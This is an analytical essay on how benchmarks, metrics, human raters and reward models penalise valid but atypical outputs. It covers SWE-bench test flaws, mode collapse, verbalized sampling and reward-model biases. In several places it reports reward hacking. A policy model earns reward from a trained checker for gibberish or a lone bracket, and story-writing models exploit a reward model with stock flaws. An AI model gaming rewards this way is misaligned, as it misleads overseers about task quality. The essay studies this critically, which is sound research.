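In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, which OpenAI summarizes as tests that reject correct solutions. Its breakdown is more informative:

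- In 35.5 percent of the problems, the tests enforced details of the implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentions, so any repair without a function of that name failed.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the description had left out. One description covered a single bug, but the human fix had dealt with three, and the tests covered them all.
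- The remaining 5.1 percent had other problems.

The best estimate of how often valid fixes were marked wrong because they differed from the one known fix is 35.5 percent, but it applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which were chosen because a strong model kept failing them. That is about 49 problems, or a tenth of the full 500. OpenAI didn't audit the remaining 362.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined all 500 problems. They gave two language models each problem's description and tests, and flagged the problem if both models predicted that a reasonable correct fix would fail. This method flagged 23 percent of the problems. On problems already known to be faulty or sound, it flagged 89 percent of the faulty ones and 4 percent of the sound ones.

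Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the flagged requirements and ran 2,186 failed fixes again, and 61 percent passed. Some of the fixes that passed must be wrong, since looser tests accept more fixes whether or not the original tests were too strict. When the researchers loosened the requirements in the same way for problems that neither model had flagged, 29 percent of the failed fixes passed.

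A test written around one fix can reject solutions for differing from that fix, even when the fix itself is odd, so not all these rejections show prototype bias. One bug report in the study by Aggarwal and Hu concerned a date selector that crashed when someone submitted a very large year. The test requires the selector to return exactly "0-0-0". A more conventional repair, which returns the submitted values as the selector already does for other invalid dates, fails. Such cases may be common, because the 30 best systems solved only 31 percent of the flagged problems on average, against 88 percent of the others. Flagged problems also tended to be harder, but the gap exceeded 50 points at every level of difficulty.

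Such figures barely show the cases most like prototype bias. Four of the supposedly sound problems that the language models flagged had tests that required one choice among several, such as an exact error message. Almost all the leading systems happened to make that choice, so hardly any submitted the kind of unusual repair that would fail these tests.

Tests like these can also reward memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its reviewers thought were almost impossible to pass. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the project's release notes. The tests required that parameter, but the problem description didn't.

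### More references, looser checkers and tests of behavior

Adding references, the obvious repair, helped less in translation than one might expect. When Freitag and colleagues used both ordinary translations as references for BLEU, τ was 0.75, no better than with the new translation alone. Using all four references also gave 0.75, and using the two paraphrased ones gave 0.79, the same as the better of them alone. BLEU accepts a match with any reference, so conventional translations still score points by matching the conventional references, and the paraphrases add few new matches.

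A longer list of references also helps only the translations it includes. If the references for the wedding sentence included "everyone there drank a toast to the bride and groom", that translation would score 1, but "the whole room toasted the newlyweds" would still score 0.

A language model used to check answers can recognize valid alternatives that nobody listed, but it may also accept wrong answers. Huang and colleagues trained a model specifically for checking, and it judged a fixed set of answers more accurately than the untrained version. After about 450 rounds of reinforcement learning, however, the model it was grading earned rewards for answers that were just a single bracket or a stretch of gibberish. Another checker, which gave its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, did not accept such answers.

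Tests of behavior go further because they don't require a solution to resemble a reference. According to its description on Harbor, DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from the company Datacurve, accepts any solution whose observable behavior is correct and doesn't use the reference fix in grading. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports Datacurve's comparison with SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, on 30 random problems from each. DeepSWE's tests rejected 1.1 percent of correct solutions, while SWE-bench Pro's rejected 24 percent. DeepSWE also accepted fewer wrong solutions (0.3 percent against 8.5). Datacurve was assessing its own product, with a language model as the judge, but OpenAI also found faults in SWE-bench Pro in a separate audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's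 problems are broken, with overly strict tests among the main causes, and withdraws OpenAI's earlier recommendation to use it.

Tests that check only behavior can still reject valid solutions, because behavior can be arbitrary too. Of the 117 problems that Aggarwal and Hu flagged in SWE-bench Verified, 78 had tests that checked observable behavior but accepted only one valid version of it, such as a particular order or the exact words of a message. To avoid this, tests must check only behavior that the request describes.

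Strengthening tests to catch more wrong solutions can again cause them to reject valid ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens the tests of SWE-bench Verified using each problem's reference fix. When the researchers inspected the results, they found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 problems required features specific to that fix, and they had to revise or remove those tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this figure counts problems with faulty tests, not the share of valid solutions that the tests would reject.

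Behavior tests also work only on output that can be run. No program can test whether guests will drink to a toast written as a weather forecast, so developers still have to compare toasts with samples or turn a sample into a rubric, a list of points to check. That rubric may include the sample's anecdote.

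## Human raters' preference for familiar text

Raters who pick the better of two outputs don't supply examples, but a reward learned from their choices can still have a prototype bias if they prefer the more familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people do prefer familiar text, and that this explains much of mode collapse, in which a trained language model gives nearly the same answer every time even though many others would be acceptable. In their opening example, a user asks for a joke about coffee five times and each time gets the same one, about a coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged.

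### Why familiar text might appeal to raters

Zhang and colleagues base their hypothesis on findings from psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure (the mere exposure effect), to judge text as better and truer when it is easy to process, and to accept information less critically when it fits their expectations.

But exposure doesn't always increase liking. In *Exposure Is Not Enough*, De Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013) showed people neutral images but kept them from being aware of some. Exposure increased liking only when people were aware of the images. *When twice is better than once* found that repetition increased liking only when other items came between the repetitions. A possible explanation is that people find an item easier to process the second time and mistake this ease for liking, unless the ease doesn't surprise them because they just saw the item.

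Raters of AI output rarely see the same response twice, so mere exposure in the strict sense probably isn't the main cause of their preference for familiar text. Most of the evidence for mere exposure comes from meaningless, neutral images, as *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* points out. Ease of processing is a more likely cause, because a new response can still have a familiar form. In one experiment from *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, 24 people preferred portraits that were easy to process, even though repeated exposure had no effect on their liking.

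Some evidence weighs against extending this to text. In *When More Words Say Less* (2026), 30 people chose between descriptions of an image. They preferred specific descriptions to wordy ones of the same length, and neither word frequency nor readability predicted their choices. But the study was small, and word frequency is a crude measure of familiarity, since a very strange text can consist entirely of common words.

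### The typicality weight

Zhang and colleagues measure familiarity with a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training on human judgments. Such a model gives a high probability to text that resembles what it was trained on. They then write the reward for a response y to a request x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p(y | x) + ε(x),

where r_true is the quality of the response, p is its probability under the base model, and ε is noise that depends only on the request. The typicality weight α is zero if raters respond only to quality. If it is positive, they give the more probable of two equally good responses a higher score. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would also reproduce their bias.

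To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same request and had equal correctness ratings, then tested whether a base model's probabilities predicted which response people had rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response that was one standard deviation more probable than the other was rated more helpful about 59 percent of the time. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

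Zhang and colleagues also examined four other datasets. Most had no separate correctness ratings, so they only counted how often the preferred response was also the more probable one. Across five base models, the rates ranged from 51.6 to 61.7 percent. They describe this as 4 to 12 points above chance, but the lowest rates are only 1.6 and 2.4 points above it. Each rate comes from 2,500 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 2 points, so the lowest is compatible with no preference. The labels in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4, not people. All these rates are weaker evidence than the HelpSteer result, because they would also exceed 50 percent if good responses simply tended to be more probable.

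### From a mild preference to a single joke

With the drift penalty from the first section, training to the optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward / β), so the reward matters more when β is small. If the reward contains α log p, this factor includes exp(α log p / β), which equals p to the power α/β. Zhang and colleagues therefore get

new probability ∝ p^γ × exp(r_true / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

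Suppose a base model tells four equally good jokes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Because the jokes are equally good, the last factor is the same for all four and cancels out. If γ is 3, the cubes of the probabilities are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001. Dividing these by their sum, 0.1, gives new probabilities of 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01, so the rarest joke is now a tenth as likely as before.

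A slight bias among raters is enough to produce this result. When β is 0.1 and α is 0.2, γ is 3. The most common joke then outscores the rarest by 0.2 × ln 4, or 0.28 points, so raters choose it over the rarest 57 percent of the time. Without bias, γ would be 1 and the four jokes would keep their original probabilities. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that any responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, however weak the penalty is.

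### Doubts about the estimate

One of two equally correct answers may still be better because it is clearer, more detailed or better suited to the person who asked. If clear answers also tend to be predictable, a preference for clarity will look like a typicality bias in the analysis. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that people tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had revised, especially for clarity, although they preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases. Such revisions probably make a text more typical and may also make it clearer, but people may also call a text clear because it feels familiar. A better test would check whether readers understand the more typical version better, for example by asking them questions about it.

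Length is another possible confounder. The later words of a long response are often easier to predict, so long responses may have a higher average probability per word. Raters may also like long responses for their detail. The analysis of HelpSteer didn't adjust for length.

The base model's probability is also an imperfect measure of how unusual the idea behind a response is. Giving a wedding toast as a weather forecast is a rare idea, but once the toast has begun that way, a phrase like "a warm front arrived from the north" is easy to predict. The forecast's average probability per word might therefore be higher than that of an ordinary toast full of odd names and private stories.

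The joke calculation also has a more technical problem. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of one), but their derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, the sum over its tokens. The same α can't apply to both. If tokens had an average log-probability of −1, applying an α of 0.57 to the sum would lower a response's score by 5.7 points for every ten extra tokens. Raters would then choose a response ten tokens longer than its rival only about once in 300 comparisons, which is implausibly rare.

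If 0.57 applies to the average instead, then γ for responses of L tokens is 1 + α/(βL). For jokes of 20 tokens and β = 0.1, γ is about 1.29, and the rarest of the four jokes falls from 10 percent to 7 percent. If 0.57 applied to the sum, γ would be 6.7 and the rarest joke would fall to about one in 12,000. So although the algebra is right, the measured bias doesn't establish that the collapse would be as large as in the example.

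The bias could still have a large effect on responses that differ more in how predictable they are. In HelpSteer, a difference of one standard deviation in predictability multiplied the odds of winning by 1.42. Training with β = 0.1 raises that factor to the tenth power, so it would multiply the odds that the model produces the more typical response by about 33. A few strangely worded responses may lose far more probability than any of the four jokes, which are almost equally predictable per token under the base model.

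### A rival explanation in the training objective

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) attribute the loss of variety to the training objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They argue that this objective reduces variety even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. If 51 percent of raters prefer one answer and 49 percent prefer another, their rewards differ by only 0.04 points, but a model that just maximizes reward will give the first answer every time.

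The penalty for drift prevents that extreme, but it also pulls the model back toward whatever it wrote before. Say that raters prefer the forecast toast to the anecdote by 60 to 40, while the starting model writes the anecdote 80 percent of the time. With β = 1, the forecast's share after training is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 27 percent.

The typical toast still dominates, although raters like it less and no one has judged unfairly.

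Xiao and colleagues count this as a bias because they think a model should give each answer as often as people prefer it. That standard is reasonable for toasts but less so for questions of fact, where a minority of raters may be wrong. To meet it, they use what they call preference matching, which replaces the drift penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that each response's optimal probability is proportional to exp(reward). In their main experiments, this reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, where zero is a perfect match.

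The four jokes help show how the two explanations are related. The table gives each joke's probability after training, in percent, assuming the typicality weight applies to whole responses.

| Training objective | Unbiased raters (α = 0) | Slightly biased raters (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Drift penalty, β = 0.1 | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 64, 27, 8, 1 |
| Preference matching | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 28, 26, 24, 21 |

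The rarest joke nearly disappears only when the raters are biased and the objective amplifies their bias. With preference matching and the same raters, it keeps 21 percent. So Zhang and colleagues may be right about the source of the reward gap, and Xiao and colleagues about why such a small gap has such a large effect.

The standard objective amplifies real differences in quality just as much. With a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of a low value, a gap of 0.01 points multiplies the odds between two responses by about 22,000, although raters would hardly notice the difference. A collapsed model is therefore evidence of a typicality bias only if the answers it still gives are more typical than their quality can explain.

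Neither group's remedy fully protects unusual responses. Preference matching over all possible strings of text would encourage gibberish, so Xiao and colleagues apply it only to responses to which the starting model assigns enough probability. The ordinary penalty still applies to the rest, which could easily include an unusual toast. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good responses that are improbable under the starting model until all good responses are equally likely. But this depends on the reward to identify good responses, and a reward with a typicality bias may score some of them too low to qualify.

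### When in training the variety disappears

Raters' preferences can reduce variety only once training uses them. Before that, most models go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate sample answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems at each stage for Tulu, a family of open models. The base model scored 45.4 percent. With ordinary prompting, the score was 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 percent after training on preferences.

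So about 70 percent of the drop came before the model learned from any comparison. Some of that early drop may be harmless, since a base model follows instructions poorly and part of its variety may come from going off topic. Even so, a bias in preference data can account for only the smaller drop that came later.

Other models lose variety at different stages of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models, called Think and Instruct, through the same three stages. Think lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, and Instruct in preference training. On three mathematics and coding tasks, preference training made Think's answers slightly more varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. Another study it cites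 traced a stock story about a lighthouse and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in an open model's training data. This second case is closer to the five sample toasts than to biased raters, because the model was imitating examples.

Collapse isn't universal, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that outputs can be more varied than the texts they are meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset. It also repeats the claim that raters favor probable text, citing Zhang and colleagues. *Verbalized Sampling* appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, but no one seems to have published a replication of the HelpSteer analysis, with or without adjusting for clarity and length.

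### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no new training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. A model that always gives its most typical response will repeat the same joke whenever it is asked for one, but even its most typical list of five contains five different jokes. The stated probabilities are supposed to bring the answers closer to the spread that the base model learned. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states this way, its average probabilities came close to how often the states appear in a large collection of training text, whereas direct requests kept producing California and Texas.

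*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports the idea behind the method. When prompted to choose among options that should be equally likely, models gave the same option in more than 94 percent of calls, although they could describe the right distribution.

The method made creative writing more varied in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but a plain list achieved much of the gain. These are their average diversity scores, in percent:

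| | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

People also rated the variety of the outputs on a four-point scale. For jokes, the plain list again scored almost as high as the list with probabilities (2.93 against 3.01), while single requests scored 1.83. For stories, the plain list scored about the same as single requests (2.76 against 2.74), and the list with probabilities scored 3.06. After preference training, the Tulu model retained 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, compared with 23.8 percent with direct requests.

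*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later found that verbalized sampling, which asks for probabilities along with the answers, did about as well as simply asking for all possible answers, or worse. The test used questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the countries of North America, and collected 50 answers to each. With GPT-4o, the plain request covered 89.8 percent of the possible answers and the request with probabilities covered 84.3 percent. With a small Llama model, the plain request covered 88.6 percent and the request with probabilities covered 89.8 percent. The reliable benefit seems to come from asking for several answers at once.

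Prompting doesn't restore all the variety that training removed. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), putting some layers of the original base model back into the trained one increased the variety of answers even when the prompt already asked for probabilities. The success of verbalized sampling also doesn't show that raters caused the collapse, because asking for five different jokes would increase variety whatever the cause.

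Longer lists also received lower quality scores. When Liu and colleagues picked a model at random for each question, the average score fell from 4.9 for single answers to 3.7 for full lists. On another set of questions, the answers in full lists were about two thirds shorter, so some of the decline in quality is probably real. But the scores came from a reward model, and if that model scores unusual answers too low, some of the measured decline is due to added variety rather than worse answers.

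## How reward models score unusual but good answers

A reward model trained on raters' choices should reproduce any preference the raters have for familiar text. But it could also weaken that preference or add one of its own, since it starts as a language model and is trained on only a limited number of comparisons. Reward models therefore need to be tested separately from raters, by checking whether they score unusual answers below ordinary ones that people find just as good. No published study seems to have done this directly, though several come close.

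### Answers of similar quality

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected human judgments of answers to open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They took 50 requests with 15 answers each and had 25 people rate every answer from 1 to 5, for 18,750 ratings. They also had 25 people compare each of ten pairs of answers per request, for another 12,500 judgments. Then they measured how closely the scores of six leading reward models followed people's average ratings.

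The correlation dropped among answers that people rated about equally and among answers they disagreed about. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people find equally good, so a system in training may overvalue one of them.

However, the correlation would drop for any imperfect measure of quality. Suppose a reward model's scores have a correlation of r with human ratings over all answers. If a filter shrinks the standard deviation of the ratings to a fraction u of what it was, and the model's errors stay the same size, the correlation becomes

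r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

To get answers of similar quality, Jiang and colleagues removed those with ratings far from the middle half of all ratings. Their strictest filter kept ratings outside the middle half only if they were within half its width of it. If ratings follow a bell curve, this filter reduces their standard deviation by about 31 percent. A reward model's correlation with the ratings would then fall from 0.50 to 0.37, even if its errors were random.

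Selecting disputed answers has a similar effect. When 25 people spread their ratings evenly over a five-point scale, the average has to be near 3, so the most disputed answers also have similar averages. The smallest of these subsets held only 15 answers, the most disputed 2 percent of 750.

We also can't tell from the drop which answers get the lower scores. A reward model that scored equally good toasts more or less at random would mark down the anecdote as often as the weather forecast, whereas prototype bias requires errors that consistently favor the typical answer. Jiang and colleagues also computed the probability of each answer under 56 language models, so their data might be enough to check whether, among answers with the same average rating, the reward rises with that probability.

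A null result would be hard to interpret, though, because language models wrote all the answers and tend to write the same things. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver. A sample written by language models probably contains few answers as unusual as the forecast.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

More direct evidence comes from very short answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and to other questions. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones in seven, eight or all ten of the models, depending on the question. Christian and colleagues compare this to the mere exposure effect.

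This resembles a bias toward typical answers, where typical means frequent, but common words may also be better answers on average. The tendency has exceptions. One of the smaller models scored "felicity" slightly above "love" in lower case, and "sonder", a recently coined word that few people know, came close behind.

Some of these preferences exist before a reward model is trained on human comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), much the same group put 54 versions of the question to ten reward models. Those built on Meta's Llama models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Google's Gemma models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The differences were medium-sized (about 0.4 standard deviations), and the same split appeared in the probabilities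 that Llama and Gemma gave these words before either was turned into a reward model.

One family of reward models favors "freedom" and another favors "love." Both answers are valid, so validity can't explain the difference. To test whether preference data removes it, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both families on identical data. The gap narrowed early in training and then leveled off. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce the gap substantially, and even then, reward models built on a third family, Qwen, differed from the other two. Another research group's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that group's method preserves more of the original language model.

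This suggests how a reward model could favor typical answers even if its raters didn't: it may keep some of its base model's preference for text that resembles the training data. The evidence is indirect, because the study compared two model families with different preferences and didn't compare common and rare answers within a family.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for a related bias in full-length answers. They scored 4,800 answers with five reward models and measured how predictable each answer was to ten language models. They then subtracted the median predictability for the other language models from the predictability for each one, which left a measure of how well an answer matched that model's particular style. This measure's correlation with the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of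 0.2 to 0.4 with the styles of some language models. Those correlations correspond to 4 to 16 percent of the variation in how the reward model ranked the answers.

Some of these correlations were negative, so a reward model could lower an answer's score for its style as well as raise it. The subtraction also removes most of what makes an answer predictable to language models in general, which is the part most relevant to prototype bias. Fein and colleagues therefore show that rewards depend on which language model's style an answer resembles, but they do not show that rewards favor typical answers. The analysis also did not control for answer quality, and some language models may write better answers than others.

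### The same answer in two dialects

To isolate the effect of wording, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, took 1,843 items from a standard test of reward models, each with a request, a better answer and a worse one. They used rule-based programs to rewrite all three in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" On average, the 17 reward models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often after the rewrite, and the drop was significant for 12 of them.

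Mire and colleagues found mixed evidence that reward models penalize valid answers written in a less common form. When they compared each answer with its own rewritten version, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher than the African American Language version, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models favored the mainstream version, nine favored African American Language, and two showed no significant difference.

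The rewritten answers may have scored low because they were awkward. Speakers of African American Language rated texts from one of the rewriting programs 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. But the human pairs came mostly from social media and weren't responses to requests, so reward models may not score them in the usual way. The study can't show which set of pairs is the better guide.

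Answers with the same meaning can also differ in quality. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used standard English more desirable than one that used African American Language. Answers in African American Language are ordinary to many of its speakers but rare in the comparisons that reward models learn from, so whether they count as unusual depends on whose standard is used. All 17 models scored the mainstream answer higher even when the request was in African American Language.

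### The average answer or a caricature

If reward models favor typical answers, training might produce average ones. Yang, Wenger and So (2026) found something like this in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, which compared five open language models with people on three tasks, including Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted a human passage as covered if at least one model passage was close to it in meaning. The models covered 46.7 percent of the fan fiction on average, while an equally large sample of other human passages covered 88.5 percent. The gap was largest for passages far from the center of what people wrote. The study tested finished models, so it doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of earlier training.

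In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the reward by training a language model to write short stories using only the score from a reward model, which had learned from people's choices between stories. The score rose throughout the 200 training steps, but quality on a separate creative writing test, judged by another language model, peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

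In a parallel run, a language model inspected a sample of stories every five steps and described flaws that the high-scoring ones shared. It found sentimental epilogues that continued well after the story had ended, villains who changed sides after one short speech, and stakes that grew to cosmic size, as in a story where a sheep's existence prevented the destruction of a continent. Each flaw then reduced a story's reward by half a point. This run peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5.

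Few people write stories like these, so the reward didn't lead to the average human story. It led to a caricature, in which features that readers may well enjoy in small amounts had grown out of proportion. A simple calculation shows how the two outcomes differ. Suppose a toast's sentimentality is a number, and the starting model's toasts follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Training uses the usual drift penalty, with β = 0.1. One reward model has a typicality weight of 0.2, so its scores are highest at the average. Another adds half a point for each unit of sentimentality, however sentimental the toast already is. The optimum is again a bell curve:

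| Bias in the reward | Mean sentimentality | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Toward typical toasts | 3 | 0.58 |
| Toward sentimental toasts | 8 | 1 |
| Both | 4.7 | 0.58 |

The bias toward typical toasts makes them more alike without changing the average. All of the toasts move to a level of sentiment that the starting model would almost never reach when the reward model is biased toward sentiment. If it has both biases, the typicality bias limits how sentimental the toasts become. The galactic stories therefore suggest that any typicality bias in that reward model was too weak to stop it from rewarding very unusual writing.

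The same reward model could still undervalue good unusual stories and overvalue bad ones, because it probably saw few unusual stories of any kind during training. Either bias can also make unusual toasts rarer. Toasts with a sentimentality of 1 or less, such as a dry weather forecast, make up 2.3 percent of the starting model's output. The bias toward typical toasts cuts this to about 0.03 percent, and the bias toward sentiment cuts it to almost zero. Only the bias toward typical toasts reduces variety in this calculation, so a study that measured variety alone would miss the bias toward sentiment.

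Correcting the reward model with more data didn't prevent exaggeration in a second task, in which the language model acted as a counselor. In that task, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. Baldo and colleagues collected about 15,000 new comparisons in which the preferred reply avoided the flaws they had found, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model. The scores it gave still rose while the quality of the replies eventually fell, and most of the flaws were new.

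### Reweighting the comparisons

Another approach keeps the existing comparisons but changes how much each one counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used it to reduce a reward model's preference for long, heavily formatted answers. They measured the preference with RM-Bench, which gives a better and a worse answer to each request and presents both in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Their reward model picked the better answer 87.6 percent of the time when that answer had the richer style, but only 42.4 percent of the time, which is below chance, when the worse answer had it.

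Wang and colleagues estimated how giving each of 74,508 training comparisons slightly more weight would change the model's errors on each kind of test pair. They then looked for the smallest change in weights that would reduce errors on pairs where style favors the worse answer, in exchange for more errors on pairs where it favors the better one. Comparisons whose effects matched this goal got more weight, and those whose effects opposed it got less. About 5 percent of the weights came out negative, so the researchers swapped the winner and loser in those comparisons. They then retrained the model from scratch with the new weights.

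The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model picked the better answer, before and after reweighting.

| Requests | Better answer has richer style | Same style | Worse answer has richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Safety, where the model should answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |

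The method worked almost exactly as intended for chat, where accuracy no longer depends on which answer has the richer style, but it changed almost nothing for code. On safety requests, the reward model began to score refusals much too highly, because a refusal is usually shorter than a proper answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this error to a small group of training comparisons in which a short refusal had lost. When they set separate goals for each type of request, the drop in accuracy on pairs where style favors the better answer shrank from 14 points to 5.6. The gain on pairs where style favors the worse answer also shrank, from 14.2 points to 10.2, and accuracy on a separate test fell by 4.3 points.

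The same method could in principle target typicality. It would need test pairs in which the better answer is the less typical one, and training comparisons that include unusual answers. Weighting can't make up for missing examples, just as it couldn't with the cups on the low shelf.

Correcting a reward model's preference for typical answers might also go too far, so that it scores answers higher just for being unusual. Something similar has happened with length. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on short and long versions of the same correct answers to math problems. An older model scored the long versions higher. The developers of several newer models had selected training data to remove that preference, but these models penalized length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

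### A test with matched pairs

A direct test would use pairs of equally valid and equally good answers to the same request, one typical and one unusual. A reward model without a typicality bias should score the typical answer higher in about half the pairs, because random errors would make individual scores differ without favoring either kind of answer.

Researchers could get such pairs by rewriting answers, as RM-Bench does, or by finding natural ones. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses natural answers to test for style bias. Its 1,000 pairs come from a large collection of human comparisons, and in each pair the style cues point to one answer while people preferred the other. Rewriting keeps the content fixed but can make the text awkward, as it may have done with the dialect pairs. Natural answers avoid this but differ in many ways, so the two answers in each pair would have to match in length,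 formatting and, where possible, author. Using both kinds of pairs would show whether the result depends on the method.

Typicality needs to be measured separately from quality. One group of people could rate how good an example each toast is of its kind. Researchers could also measure each toast's distance from the center of a large set of human toasts, much as Yang and colleagues did with fan fiction, and count how often its main idea occurs in that set. These measures correspond roughly to the ideal, central and frequent senses of "typical". A base model's probability wouldn't be enough, since it doesn't always reflect how unusual an idea is.

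Matching toasts for quality is hard because ratings are noisy. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, an average over 25 people has a standard error of 0.2. Suppose typical toasts have a mean quality of 3.6 and atypical ones a mean of 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each group. An atypical toast with an average rating of 3.6 is probably overrated, and its expected quality is only 3.48. A fair reward model would then score the typical toast slightly higher, and the test would show a bias that doesn't exist. To avoid this, researchers could select the pairs using one group's ratings, then use a second group's ratings to check that the typical and atypical toasts are equal in quality on average.

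The raters may have a typicality bias themselves, which is harder to correct. If they underrate unusual toasts, an unusual toast that gets the same rating as a typical one is better. A reward model that copied the raters would score the two equally and appear unbiased. Pairs matched on ratings can therefore reveal only the bias that a reward model adds to that of its raters. Measuring the total bias requires evidence of quality that doesn't depend on people's preferences. This could be how well readers of an explanation answer questions about its content, or whether guests laugh and drink after a toast, although testing toasts this way would require observing many weddings.

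The test should also include pairs with a clear difference in quality, to confirm that the reward model can recognize good answers to these requests at all. How researchers present the pairs also affects the scores. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, a 2026 study of social bias in reward models, found that five models scored between 0.417 and 0.585 on a set of moral judgments under one format, and between 0.693 and 0.787 with an instruction that fitted the task. Because reward models inherit preferences from their base models, the test should cover several base models, ideally trained on identical preference data.

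The average score gap between typical and unusual good answers matters as much as how often the typical answer scores higher, because training can turn a small but consistent gap into a large difference in what the system writes.

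## Why a designer might want atypical outcomes penalized

A designer may penalize unusual outcomes on purpose. When a system searches hard for whatever its reward scores highest, an outcome unlike any of the examples may be a good new idea or an exploit that scores well without meeting the goal. A designer who can't tell which it is may accept losing some good ideas to avoid exploits, especially if an exploit could do serious harm.

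### Screwdrivers and burritos

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) proposed that systems should learn "conservative concepts", which exclude highly atypical examples and edge cases. They imagine a system that has to make screwdrivers after seeing detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two sets may also admit extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper and easier to make. The strictest rule admits only exact copies of the scanned screwdrivers, which the system can't make. Taylor and colleagues want a concept between these two, so that the system makes "a pretty average screwdriver".

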